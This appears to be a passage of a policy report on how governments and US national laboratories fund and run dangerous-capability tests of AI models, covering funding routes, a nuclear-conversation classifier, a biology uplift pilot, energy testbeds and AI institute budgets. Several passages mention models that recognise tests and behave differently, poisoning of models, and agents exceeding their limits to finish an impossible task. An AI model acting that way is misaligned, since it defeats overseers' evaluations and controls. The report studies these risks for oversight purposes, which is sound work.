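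NIST wants evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they mean and what they have assumed. It also recommends considering statistical models that estimate each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty together. When NIST tried this on results from 22 language models, it found differences that an average would hide. One group of models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On problems about simple tables, the models' results on any one question were fairly consistent, but some questions were much harder for them than others. On problems about spotting invalid arguments, their results on the same question varied more between attempts. This difference matters for dangerous tasks because an attacker who can keep trying gains more from a model that fails some of the time on every task than from one that always fails on the same tasks.

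NIST's advice on running tests is less settled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026, and the international network was still citing the draft in July. In August, NIST (2026) requested comments on another document, AI 200-2. The network's guidance leaves out uplift trials and refers evaluators elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, so it is of limited help with either test described here.

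### When nothing goes wrong

Sometimes a test produces no dangerous result at all. If each run has a chance p of going wrong, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest value of p that the clean record leaves plausible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
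| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

The last row matches the aviation accident rate that Huw Price suggested as a crude limit for AI risk. When the number of runs, n, is large, the bound is close to 3/n.

Even 30 million runs with no observed failure would be enough only if the runs were independent and resembled real use, and if the testers would have noticed a failure. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the runs don't resemble real use, and adding more of them doesn't fix that. Burden warns that poor evaluations can make people too confident that a system is free of bias or deception.

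The same arithmetic applies to events outside the laboratory. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That is evidence against the view that a catastrophe was certain, but a single launch without one only puts an upper bound of 95% on the probability that such a launch leads to catastrophe.

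### From a score to a decision

Suppose a government decides to restrict any model that completes at least 5 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack. A model with a true success rate of 30% would reach the threshold about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fall short about 17% of the time. With 40 attempts and a threshold of 18, both errors would happen less than 4% of the time. More attempts cost more money, and the government still has to decide, on grounds other than statistics, whether it would rather restrict a safe model or release a dangerous one.

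In biology, experts also have not agreed how much uplift would be "meaningful", as Hong and colleagues point out. If a government had set the threshold at a doubling of the success rate, their interval of 0.74 to 2.62 would have included it. Officials would then need a rule for inconclusive results, such as keeping safeguards in place until a larger trial has results.

Evaluators should set thresholds before they see the results, since anyone who sets them afterwards can choose the answer. Changing a threshold later is sometimes reasonable. After their trial had finished, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus required for success in one task to a fifth of the original figure, because the materials they supplied had made the original target unrealistic. They did this before learning which participants had used AI, and they reported it. An unreported change would be an example of the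 ["incomplete, misleading, or selectively reported information"] that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns governments may rely on without well-designed evaluations.

### Why no test gives a probability of extinction

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a category called "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", which covers dangers such as loss of control and self-replication. Lower scores mean safer behaviour on the test's tasks, so the scores are useful for comparing models. Despite the category's name, a score of 20% would not mean a one in five chance of extinction.

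Calculating the chance of such a catastrophe would require multiplying the probabilities that a person or an AI system attempts it, that each step succeeds given the ones before it, that defences fail, and that nobody survives or humanity never recovers. The biology trial is evidence about part of one step, for beginners using 2025 models. "The Last Ones" is evidence about one step of a different attack, with the defences removed.

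The number of attempts matters as much as the chance that each succeeds. An attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success would probably fail if one person tried it, but with a thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10%. Capability tests cannot measure how many people will try. No data exist on the final step, the same gap that Narayanan and Kapoor point out in forecasts of extinction.

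People can fill these gaps with their own judgement, as Carlsmith did when he gave each of his six premises a probability. A test result may justify changing one of those probabilities, but the others would remain untested estimates.

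## How US laboratories are assigned, paid and given access

If officials want to know whether an unreleased AI model would help somebody enrich uranium, weapons scientists at Livermore could probably find out. But first the government has to assign them the question and pay for their time, and the developer has to let them use the model. The terms of these arrangements affect what the scientists can ask and whom they can tell.

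### Four ways to pay

Most of the laboratories' money comes from the Energy Department's own programmes. Congress funds a programme, such as nuclear nonproliferation, and the programme's managers choose the work, often from proposals by laboratory scientists. According to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026), the 17 laboratories' costs in the year to September 2025 were $23.7 billion, excluding major construction, and the department covered $19.7 billion of that. If the NNSA wants a question about enrichment answered, it can pay for the work this way without involving another agency.

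Laboratories also fund research they choose themselves, called laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD), by adding a percentage to the cost of their other work, including work for outside customers. At Sandia's rate of 5.48%, a $1 million project for another agency provides about $55,000 for LDRD. Scientists propose projects and the laboratory's leaders choose among them, but the department must agree to each one before work starts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory received 157 proposals for 2025 and funded 109 of them with $27.5 million, according to its *LDRD Program Announces FY25 Projects* (2025).

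Congress caps LDRD at 6% of the department's funding for the laboratories. The cap dates from a 2014 spending act, and lawmakers added it to the permanent code in December 2025 (U.S. Code, *Funding for laboratory directed research and development*, 2025). A separate law sets a range of 5% to 7% for the three weapons laboratories. Their 2025 rates, from 5.48% to 5.92%, met both rules.

The 17 laboratories spent $1.01 billion on LDRD in 2025, or 4.25% of their costs. This paid for 2,648 projects at an average of about $380,000 each. The three weapons laboratories spent two thirds of the total. Spending was 29% higher than the $783 million reported in the Department of Energy's *FY 2022 DOE LDRD Report to Congress* (2024).

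Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) is the obvious way for staff to investigate a danger before any official has asked about it. But laboratories don't use this money only for their own ideas. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, lists LDRD among the funding sources for the government's main AI-for-science programme.

Other federal agencies and some private customers paid for the remaining $4.0 billion of work in 2025. These customers accounted for 30% of costs at Idaho National Laboratory and 29% at Sandia, but only 7% at Los Alamos. The customer chooses the question the laboratory studies. Each proposal to a federal agency must show how much of the price will go into Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), and any LDRD that Homeland Security pays for must support that department's missions.

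Finally, a laboratory and a company can sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) and decide together what question to study. Either side may contribute staff or equipment. The company may also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot pay the company. Federal technology-transfer law gives the company the option of an exclusive licence, for an agreed purpose, to inventions that laboratory staff make under the agreement. It also lets both sides keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years, by which time several newer generations of models will probably have replaced the one they studied.

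| Source of money | Who chooses the question | Who usually owns inventions | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department programme | The department's managers | The laboratory's contractor, with a free licence for the government | Laboratory staff, after a security review |
| LDRD | The laboratory, with the department's agreement | The laboratory's contractor, with a free licence for the government | Laboratory staff, after a security review |
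| Another agency or a private customer | The customer | The contractor in most federal work; a private customer paying the full cost can often take ownership | Laboratory staff, within the customer's conditions |
| CRADA | The laboratory and the company | Each side owns what its own staff invent, and the company can license the laboratory's share | Both sides, except for material the agreement protects |

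Individual contracts differ from these usual terms. Ownership of inventions matters less in evaluation than in most research, and publication matters more, because evaluators mainly produce test questions and scores. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, publishes summaries of its finished Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) projects. But nobody may publish classified results, whoever paid for them, so the public would probably never see the answer to the enrichment question.

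### How testing AI became the laboratories' job

In Executive Order 14110, President Biden gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan and start building tools for evaluating AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to cover outputs that could create nuclear, biological, chemical or energy-security dangers. He also told the Commerce Department to work with the Energy Department on testbeds.

The *Memorandum of Understanding* between the Department of Energy and the Department of Commerce, signed in the summer of 2024, divides AI testing between them. The Energy Department leads classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats, and carries out both kinds for chemical and biological threats. Commerce leads unclassified tests for a wider set of dangers, including hacking, autonomy and loss of control. It also negotiates with AI companies for access on behalf of both departments.

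Neither department has the lead on classified tests of hacking or loss of control. The National Security Agency could do some of that work, but it is not a party to the memorandum.

The memorandum is not legally binding and provides no funding. Each department pays its own costs, so a laboratory that tests a model under the memorandum must still fund the work from one of the usual sources. Commerce cannot give orders to laboratory staff, who take part at the direction of the Energy Department or the NNSA.

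The TRAINS taskforce followed in November 2024, chaired by the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025. The Department of Energy named the ten laboratories that joined at the launch: the three weapons laboratories, Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. Members contribute their own experts and equipment, develop tests together and carry out joint red teaming.

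The memorandum did not lapse when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, because it relies on older laws for its authority. Its five-year term runs until August 2029, although either department can leave with 30 days' notice. In May 2026, NIST updated its TRAINS launch announcement to say that the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies. A March 2026 NIST presentation still listed the Department of Energy as a member but did not list individual laboratories.

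The subjects of the tests may have changed more. The 2024 memorandum included autonomy and loss of control among the subjects for Commerce to test. In the March 2026 presentation, NIST described the centre's national-security evaluations as covering cyber, chemical and biological abilities. This later list omits loss of control, the danger that matters most to the existential-risk argument. However, one slide is not a full account of a programme, and the centre might test for loss of control under another heading.

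### What each kind of access permits

Testers with an ordinary public account get the same model and safeguards as any customer. This is the right version for testing whether the safeguards work, and outside researchers can repeat the test. But every question goes to the developer's servers, so a cleared scientist cannot enter classified information. Developers' terms of service also tend to forbid attempts to defeat the safeguards, though CAISI's agreements with developers waive those terms, according to NIST.

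By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some on models not yet released. Developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports. Testers can then measure what a model can do, but the Livermore scientists still can't ask their secret questions if the model runs on the company's ordinary servers.

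To compare a model's answers with classified data without the company seeing either, the laboratories need the model on a classified system. They can do the most if they have its weights on their own computer. They can then rerun the test later on exactly the same model, train it further to draw out hidden abilities, or examine its internals for signs that it recognises a test. The developer takes a larger risk, because a copy of its most valuable product is stored outside the company.

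NIST writes that the 2026 agreements "support testing in classified environments", which could mean that developers hand over model weights or that the model runs on a secure cloud service. The closest public example of a developer handing over weights is OpenAI's reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, but that partnership is mainly for using the models in research. If a developer has published a model's weights, a laboratory can copy them onto a classified machine without asking the developer.

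The memorandum allows the Energy Department to brief Commerce staff on the scientists' findings if the staff hold clearances and need to know. TRAINS also aims to send findings to other national-security agencies, and CAISI can share results confidentially with a developer to help it improve its safeguards. None of these arrangements requires anyone to disclose the findings to the public.

### The Genesis Mission

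Since November 2025, the laboratories' biggest AI project has been the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The department is connecting its supercomputers, data and scientific instruments into one platform. According to its *FACT SHEET* (2026), it is also directing research at 33 national "challenges", up from an initial 26.

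The main call for projects, worth $293 million, opened in March 2026. Teams could apply for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months or $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). In July the department selected 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest will receive $60 million to help build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. In October the department added 12 large awards worth $159 million, and the first-year total reached 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

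Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly in kind. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* describes the contributions as computing time, access to models and tokens. AMD is a partner in one new supercomputer, and Oracle and Nvidia are partners in two more. The $2.5 billion is hard to compare with a government grant because it depends on how the companies price their own products.

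More than 15 federal agencies have together committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. As part of the mission, the Defense Department and the NNSA plan to use AI to design, test and certify parts for conventional and nuclear weapons faster.

The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion in 2027 for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing, which would run the Genesis Mission. *The President's 2027 Budget* earmarks the money for seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Both chambers rejected the request, and a Senate draft in November offered about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. While Congress negotiates, the laboratories are working at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock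 One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, who directs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for it.

### How much goes to testing

The Department of Energy's official AI budget, in its *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, has no line for testing AI. The budget covers AI work across the whole department, not just Genesis. Three of its lines look most likely to include some testing.

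| Budget line, $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Related work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity for the energy system | 33.5 | 25.5 | 17.8 | An AI testbed, and defences against attackers who use AI |
| NNSA nuclear nonproliferation | 47.9 | 51.5 | 52.4 | Possibly red teaming for nuclear knowledge, along with AI for detecting secret weapons programmes |
| Advanced computing research | 89.9 | 117.0 | 119.5 | Methods for checking new AI, along with mathematics and computer science |
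| These three lines | 171.3 | 194.0 | 189.7 | |
| All AI spending | 769.0 | 888.9 | 1,969.0 | |

A reasonable guess is that testing AI for danger received a few per cent of the 2026 budget, while building and using AI received more than nine tenths. The three lines make up 22% of the 2026 total, but most of the computing research is about making AI work better. The other two lines come to $77 million, or 9%, and also pay for tools that use AI. The share for testing could be higher than this estimate, because the NNSA's $220 million weapons line might include some testing too.

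The 2027 request would reduce testing's share. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes how the new office would spend its $1.2 billion on supercomputers, their operation and related infrastructure, with no mention of testing models for danger. Excluding that office, the department's AI request is 13% below the 2026 total. The department says its programme for securing AI in the energy system would continue at a "slightly" lower level than in 2025, but the budget line that appears to contain it would fall by almost half.

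The Genesis projects are also overwhelmingly about using AI. None of the 21 topics in the 2026 call covered testing models for dangerous abilities, and the closest was cybersecurity for scientific work that relies on AI. Teams with small awards must evaluate their systems, but the evaluation has to show that AI gives their research an advantage.

Some testing probably takes place in the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which builds shared AI tools for Genesis and has teams called "Model Evaluation", "Safety and Security" and "AI Self Improvement". The third name recalls Bostrom's scenario, though the department may mean something far more modest. FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* reports that the consortium shared $320 million with a scientific cloud service and other projects, but that figure does not show how much each team received.

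The public budget does not give enough detail to calculate exactly how much is spent on testing. The NNSA funds the security-related Genesis challenges separately, and the cost of classified tests may be included in the budgets of much larger programmes. Laboratories fund LDRD projects from overhead, so AI work funded this way may not appear under its own name. If Livermore tested a frontier model for the Defense Department, the spending would not have to appear in the Energy Department's AI budget. The Energy Department's accounts for outside customers give a total for each laboratory but do not break it down by subject.

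## What national laboratories have tested and found

The NNSA's work with Anthropic is the closest public counterpart to the uranium question. Starting in April 2024, the agency's staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment, looking for ways the models could help nuclear weapons spread. Neither partner has published the findings. In August 2025, the NNSA and Anthropic announced a safeguard that resulted from the tests.

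### A filter for nuclear conversations

The safeguard is a classifier, a program that labels conversations about nuclear technology as concerning or harmless, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic says the partners built it without sharing their secrets. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level low enough to share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, then used example prompts from the NNSA to generate test questions, so the agency never had to read customers' conversations. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

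The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test set had more than 300 prompts, none from real users.

Those figures determine the mix of prompts. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. If h is the harmful share of the test set, then 0.052h = 0.038, and h is about 0.73. The 300 prompts therefore included about 220 harmful ones and 80 harmless ones. Finding no false alarms in 80 prompts is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.7%, by the same formula used for any test with no observed failures.

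In real use, harmful requests are extremely rare, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than it did in the test. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot and 100 of them are genuine attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon. The share of alarms that are real is

dh / [dh + f(1 − h)]

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and h is now 0.00001.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real attempts caught | Share of alarms that are real |
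|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370,000 | 95 | About 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | About 1 in 2 |

Anthropic would need about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, and about 300,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.001%. The true rate across all conversations is probably well under 3.7%, because most conversations never mention anything nuclear. The classifier did raise false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic says a second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless.

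The detection rate may also overstate how well the classifier works. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used synthetic prompts from the NNSA collaboration both to train the classifier and to test it. Someone who disguised a question in a way the list did not cover might get past it more than 5% of the time. The one specific example Anthropic gave of the classifier catching prompts in real use involved its own red teamers, who had not been told it was running. That is a fair blind test, but the red teamers were writing deliberately alarming prompts.

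The numbers are good enough to justify using the classifier as a first screen, followed by further checks. They do not show whether Claude's answers to dangerous questions would be useful, which was the NNSA's original question, because the classifier can recognise a dangerous question regardless of how Claude would answer it.

### Ten beginners and a bacterium

Los Alamos and OpenAI announced their biology study in July 2024. OpenAI (2024) said that experts and novices would try laboratory tasks with GPT-4o, speaking to the model and showing it their equipment through a camera. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) mentioned only experts as participants. The results, published in December 2025, came from a study that included no experts and used a different model.

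*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet without AI. Everyone had to insert a ring of DNA into *E. coli*, grow the bacteria, and get them to make proinsulin, the substance that cells turn into insulin. The work took three days, and people who failed could try again. The researchers then checked the finished samples for proinsulin with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass.

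| Result | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mass spectrometer found proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If ChatGPT made no difference, its users would still lead by at least this much on the first attempt about a quarter of the time by chance. For the other two rows, this would happen half the time. With five people in each group, only a gap of four or more successes would have been statistically significant. The researchers call the study a pilot and say its results are "consistent with" uplift, but that it was too small to establish any.

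Two of the study's problems would have remained even with more participants. An expert offered help to people who got stuck, so some of the successes in both groups were partly due to that help. The task was also too easy. Most of the people without AI finished it, and a test like this can detect uplift only if the control group usually fails. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making future tasks harder with time limits, missing ingredients or mislabelled samples, and dividing them into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one.

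The most useful findings came from watching people work. In early trials, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text. The model's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that didn't have one. The researchers think a safeguard could exploit this weakness, for example by having models refuse to give detailed instructions for common laboratory equipment. Such refusals would also hinder many biology students.

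They also argue that uplift studies should drop formal significance tests, because people differ too much in skill and motivation, and should instead describe how AI changes what people do. This is reasonable advice for someone designing a safeguard. But an official deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how much it helps, and that requires a larger controlled trial like the one with 153 beginners, though even that trial struggled to give a clear answer.

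Before the paper came out, Los Alamos National Laboratory described the pilot more boldly in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), which says that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors" and that participants learned to produce and purify insulin. The later paper supports neither statement as written, because the comparison was inconclusive and the participants' task ended with a pellet of bacteria ready for analysis. The laboratory paid for the study from its LDRD budget, and OpenAI supplied the models and technical help.

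### Testbeds for the power grid

In the energy sector, the laboratories have built testbeds but have published very little about the results. Livermore launched Mjölnir in April 2026 and Stormbreaker in July. Sandia's project is called Scaled Testing for AI Systems (STAISYS).

| Testbed | What goes in | What happens to it | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mjölnir | An AI model for running or planning part of an energy system | Simulated attackers try to manipulate it or extract private data | Unsafe mistakes, leaks, and performance after a failure |
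| Stormbreaker | A language model or agent, with its instructions and tools | Testers change one part of the set-up at a time, or make the task steadily harder | The effect of each change, and the point at which the model fails |
| STAISYS | An AI system for critical energy infrastructure | It runs in a simulated version of that infrastructure, including under cyberattack | How well it works in those conditions |

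Mjölnir is for utilities and their suppliers, who upload their own models. A tester might, for instance, slightly alter a forecasting model's meter readings and see how much its forecast changes. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users can compare models and see which is the most robust "and by what margin". This is ordinary product testing, worth doing regardless of concerns about AI escaping control.

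Stormbreaker helps testers find out when a low score comes from weak elicitation. A standard benchmark changes only the model, but a model that fails to break into a simulated substation might succeed with a better scanning tool. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods, "configuration transfer", which varies one component at a time, and "limit discovery", which raises the difficulty until the model fails. Limit discovery should stay useful for longer than a fixed set of tasks, which eventually becomes too easy for the best models.

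STAISYS is one of four Sandia projects in AI-FORTS, an Energy Department programme on AI and energy security that began in 2024, according to ExecutiveGov. The department published no scores from the two Livermore testbeds when it launched them, and public descriptions of STAISYS include no results either.

Another Sandia project, C2E2, uses AI to defend energy networks. In results from AI-FORTS, the department reported 95% accuracy in detecting and locating cyber threats. As with the nuclear classifier, this figure means little without the false-alarm rate. If one hour in a thousand contained an attack, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

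### Scientists' impressions and scientists' measurements

On 28 February 2025, staff at nine laboratory sites spent a day trying frontier models on problems from their own work. OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* reports that about 1,500 scientists entered more than 20,000 prompts on more than 4,000 research questions. The scientists used OpenAI's o3-mini and, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Nearly 50 people from Sandia joined the Los Alamos event.

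The published results are mostly opinions. Russell Bent, a mathematician who studies energy networks, said that a model had found many of the known ways to describe a natural gas system and written code that fitted into his existing program. The physicist Kipton Barros found the models useful for learning about unfamiliar fields but worried about their reliability. Jason Pruet thought AI could speed up the country's scientific progress, "based on the energy in the room".

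Participants' enthusiasm is a poor measure of scientific progress. The scientists brought their own problems, so the set of tasks was neither fixed nor random. No matching group worked on the same problems without AI, so nobody knows how much time it saved. A convincing wrong answer could also get a good rating on the day and later waste a month of a scientist's time. A controlled measurement would randomly assign problems to people with and without AI, record how long they took, and have experts mark the answers without knowing which ones involved AI.

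In November 2024, Argonne National Laboratory held a session in which researchers had 180 conversations with OpenAI's o1-preview. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy et al., 2025) reports that 51% of the researchers compared such models to PhD students or postdocs, and 59% thought the models noticeably improved productivity. Half rated the solutions as strong or exceptional, but only 21% found them notably novel.

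The same paper reports that the leading models, including o1-preview, solved only 7.7% of the 80 research programming problems in the SciCode benchmark. Both results can be right, because each SciCode problem has about four parts on average and a model gets credit only if every part and the final program work. A model that got each part right slightly more than half the time, independently of the others, would solve about 8% of the problems. A researcher working alongside such a model could correct its mistakes as they appeared and might think of it as a bright student.

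EAIRA is Argonne's method for judging AI research assistants, and it combines four kinds of test because each has a different weakness.

- **Multiple-choice questions** are quick to mark but mainly test knowledge.
- **Open-ended questions** test reasoning in more depth but are harder to mark.
- **Lab-style experiments** have an expert work through a real research problem with several models and grade each answer. They are realistic but slow.
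- **Field-style experiments** analyse large numbers of everyday conversations between scientists and models. They cover far more ground but reveal less about any one failure.

Even the multiple-choice questions took a lot of work. Staff and an AI model wrote 980, and by the time of the paper reviewers had assessed 317 and accepted 254 of those, or 80%. Cappello and colleagues cite an acceptance rate of about 25% as a sign that good questions are hard to write, but they get that rate by counting every unreviewed question as a rejection. More worrying, when several people reviewed the same question, they agreed on whether to accept it only 61% of the time.

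In one lab-style experiment, researchers asked models to design a way of saving backup copies of a large AI model during training without slowing the training down. A prize-winning 2024 paper had already described a solution. Perplexity Pro, which can search the web, found the paper and earned top marks on several steps. Researchers would want an assistant to do this, but it is weak evidence that the model could have worked out the solution itself. GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the central idea, and o1-preview needed one. Argonne's version of o1-preview also came with extra instructions about science, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the newer model. Stormbreaker's method of changing one thing at a time would separate the effect of the model from that of the instructions.

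For the field-style test, the team used another AI model, Llama 3.3, to score 125 of the Argonne conversations on 29 scientific skills. It gave o1-preview high scores for knowledge and clear explanation and low scores for weighing evidence, designing experiments and reasoning about causes. Cappello and colleagues warn that people still need to check these scores, since AI judges produce false information and tend to score too high.

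EAIRA also includes a safety test called CHEMRISK, which Argonne developed with experts at Livermore. Its questions cover molecules, including the density and stored energy of explosive materials. On a small part of the test, o1 got every question about molecular properties right, while GPT-4o got 40% right. Both scored 60% on predicting the products of chemical reactions. The team describes CHEMRISK as a proof of concept. Being able to estimate the density of an explosive is far from being able to help someone make one safely.

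Informal trials have the clear advantage of speed. *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* (Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) reported on o1-preview within five weeks of its release. The biology results appeared 17 months after the announcement, by which time newer models had overtaken o1. Laboratories will probably need both quick and slow trials, using the quick ones to decide what to test more thoroughly.

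### Oak Ridge and the security of AI itself

Oak Ridge set up its Center for AI Security Research in September 2023. Its early partners were the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security, both of which need to know whether the AI tools they adopt will withstand enemy attacks.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Center for AI Security Research studies attacks on AI systems. An attacker can "poison" a model by slipping bad examples into its training data. *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research* also describes a simpler attack: putting a few pieces of black tape on a stop sign so that a car's autopilot doesn't recognise it. The centre chose four initial areas of study: cybersecurity, identifying people from physical features, analysing maps and satellite images, and detecting the spread of nuclear weapons.

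Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* says the laboratory's tools now include Photon, which uses the Frontier supercomputer to run huge numbers of tests on a model at once, and Lantern, a set of interactive tools for attacking models. The laboratory's centre for this work can also test AI defences against malware on a simulated network. The laboratory calls it the country's "premier" centre for such work but gives no test results to support this.

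Edmon Begoli, the centre's founding director, told The Washington Times in 2024 that an AI system could become so widespread that people "cannot go back and delete it from everything", and could then do harm by being very good at a misaligned task. This is close to Carlsmith's picture of a system with too many copies to remove. But Inside Defense reported that the centre's experts considered data poisoning and existing security flaws the most pressing risks, and the centre's published programme is mostly about those. Begoli's concern about humanity helps explain why the work might matter, but the centre has not shown by experiment that an AI system could pose this danger.

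### Which dangers the tests address

| Work | Danger it bears on most | What outsiders can judge |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA red teaming of Claude | Nuclear catastrophe | Nothing, because the findings are secret |
| Nuclear classifier | Nuclear catastrophe | The headline rates, from a small synthetic test |
| Los Alamos biology study | Biological catastrophe | The full results, which are inconclusive |
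| CHEMRISK | Misuse of explosives | A few early scores |
| Stormbreaker | Attacks on the power grid, and unreliable AI in it | The method only |
| Mjölnir and STAISYS | Unreliable or insecure AI in energy systems | The method only |
| Scientists' sessions and the rest of EAIRA | Unreliable research assistants | Opinions from the sessions, fuller data from EAIRA |
| Oak Ridge centre | Insecure AI systems | The aims and tools |

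The biology study is the most relevant to the debate about existential threats, because RAND could not rule out extinction through engineered disease. But the study tested a routine technique on harmless bacteria, many steps away from a pandemic that could kill everyone. The argument about loss of control depends on whether an AI system would act against its operators' wishes or resist being switched off, and none of the published work tests this.

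More of the evidence may become classified. NNSA (2025) announced that Venado had moved to a classified network, so scientists will rarely be able to publish what they learn from the OpenAI models that run on it. Classification does not explain every gap. A utility that finds a flaw in its grid software has commercial reasons not to disclose it, and Oak Ridge could describe tests on public models without revealing anything about weapons.

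Stormbreaker could provide some of the missing evidence on loss of control. Testers could give an agent a legitimate job in a simulated grid, make the job impossible, as OpenAI did by accident before the Hugging Face attack, and see whether the agent exceeds its limits to finish it. The Energy Department has described Stormbreaker as a way to study what AI can do for attackers and defenders, but has not announced such a test.

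## Government AI institutes and public research grants

The national laboratories have published no test of whether an AI agent will go beyond its instructions in order to finish a job. UK AISI ran tests of this kind in the summer of 2026. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, has much less money. According to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026), it also has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and now reports informally to the White House.

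### Institutes without a law of their own

Ministers and officials created CAISI and UK AISI, and no statute sets out either institute's duties. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at an AI company is legally required to follow CAISI's advice. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either.

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, and he offered and then withdrew an amendment for that amount, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops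 a bill from exceeding the appropriators' ceiling. It expects that the bill would leave the centre's work much the same, with a little more money and less risk of a hostile administration abolishing it.

In July 2026 the British prime minister moved UK AISI from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports him and his ministers. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced the move along with a new AI taskforce. A prime minister can reorganise a directorate like this without an act of Parliament, so a successor could break it up the same way.

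In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), a letter to the institute's director, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for an answer. The date offered fell in a recess, when the committee's members would be away.

The two bodies also differ over politics. When the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, the minister told Parliament that its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias". NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $5 million for CAISSI to research and publish evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". A further $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems.

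### Checking the budgets

The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. The $10 million matches what Congress set aside in fiscal 2026, and FedScoop reports the same amount for each of the two years before. NIST puts the centre's existing base funding at $11 million. IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million, and Transformer reaches about the same figure by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology.

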